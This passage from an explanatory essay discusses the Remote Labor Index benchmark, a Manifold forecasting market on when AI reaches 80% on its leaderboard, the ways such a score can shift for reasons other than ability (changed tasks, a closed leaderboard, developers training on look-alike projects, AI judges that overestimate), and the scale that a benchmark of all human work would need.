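AI may still be able to do work that the index doesn't test. A system that could complete every project could presumably also do the writing that the researchers left out because it was too easy. Mazeika and colleagues go further and argue that AI capable of all current remote work, without special training for the test, would probably have general skills that also let it learn new jobs. That is plausible for other office work but much less convincing for nursing or roofing, because the index doesn't test whether a machine can lift a patient or climb a ladder.

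### Betting on the leaderboard

A benchmark gives forecasters a published number to predict. Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* resolves according to the score on Scale AI's leaderboard. In March 2026, when the best score was still below 5%, traders gave 65% to 2027, 19% to 2028, 9% to 2026 and 2% to 2025, although 2025 had already ended. The market had only seven traders.

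The year they favoured looks reasonable so far. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds of success on a project rose about 27-fold, from about 1:39 to about 7:10. To reach 80%, or 4:1, the odds must grow another 5.7-fold. At the same rate, that would take less than seven months, until around the middle of 2027. But the larger budgets contributed to the earlier growth, and they may not keep growing as fast.

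Even a correct forecast of AI's abilities could lose the bet, because several other things can affect the leaderboard:

- **The tasks may change.** Suppose a system completes 192 of the 240 projects, exactly 80%. If the organisers then replace 100 of those projects with harder ones and the system completes only 20 of the new ones, its score drops to 47%, although it is as capable as before. If they make the change before anyone reaches 80%, the date could move by years.
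- **The leaderboard may close.** Human evaluation is slow and expensive. If Scale AI stopped testing new systems in 2028, with the best score at 70%, the question would settle as "2030 or later" even if AI could do every project by 2029. That is also the answer if AI reaches 80% in 2030, or never does.
- **Developers may tune their systems to the test.** The organisers keep 230 of the projects private, so a developer can't simply train a system on the answers. But the researchers paid freelancers an average of only $41 for each past project. At that price, a developer could buy 10,000 similar ones for $410,000 and train a system on them. Its score could then rise much faster than its ability to do other remote work.
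- **The judges may change.** If an AI judge replaced the human evaluators and overestimated scores as much as it did for Opus 4.8, a system that deserved 35% would get 80%.

Small differences between published scores could also decide the question. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5, while the leaderboard showed 15.8%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the 16.1% score covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, and it would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all the others. The Center for AI Safety runs a second leaderboard, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* uses results from both, but Manifold's question specifies which one counts.

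Luck can also raise a score. With 240 projects, a system that would succeed on 77% of all such work has about a 15% chance of scoring 80% or more. If developers submitted five such systems and their results were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one reached 80%. A question about the first system to pass 80% will therefore tend to resolve somewhat before any system can succeed on 80% of all such work.

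### Sampling all human work

A benchmark of full automation would have to draw its tasks from all paid work, in proportion to the hours people spend on each kind. It would include physical work in real homes and on real building sites, and work with colleagues, customers and patients. Some tasks would have to last for months and begin with instructions as vague as those employees get. It would also have to keep tasks that AI could already do. To match a definition that covers "every task" people do at the time, it would need to add new kinds of work as they appeared.

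Benchmarks built from paid work would need to compare AI with several human workers on each task to show whether it had beaten the average worker, as one reading of HLMI requires, or nine out of ten professionals, as LEAP's definition does. They would also have to record what the AI cost, including the time people spent checking its work, and how much damage its worst mistakes would have done.

The sample would have to be very large. If a system completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without failing, its true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing each of O\*NET's 923 occupations this thoroughly would take 276,900 tasks. At GDPval's average of $361 for an expert's work, one human version of each task would cost about $100 million. Reviewing one AI system's work at $86 per task would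 add $24 million, and physical tasks would probably cost more. Even a perfect result would allow for a failure rate of up to 1% in each occupation, so it could support a claim that machines can do 99% of tasks, but not all of them.
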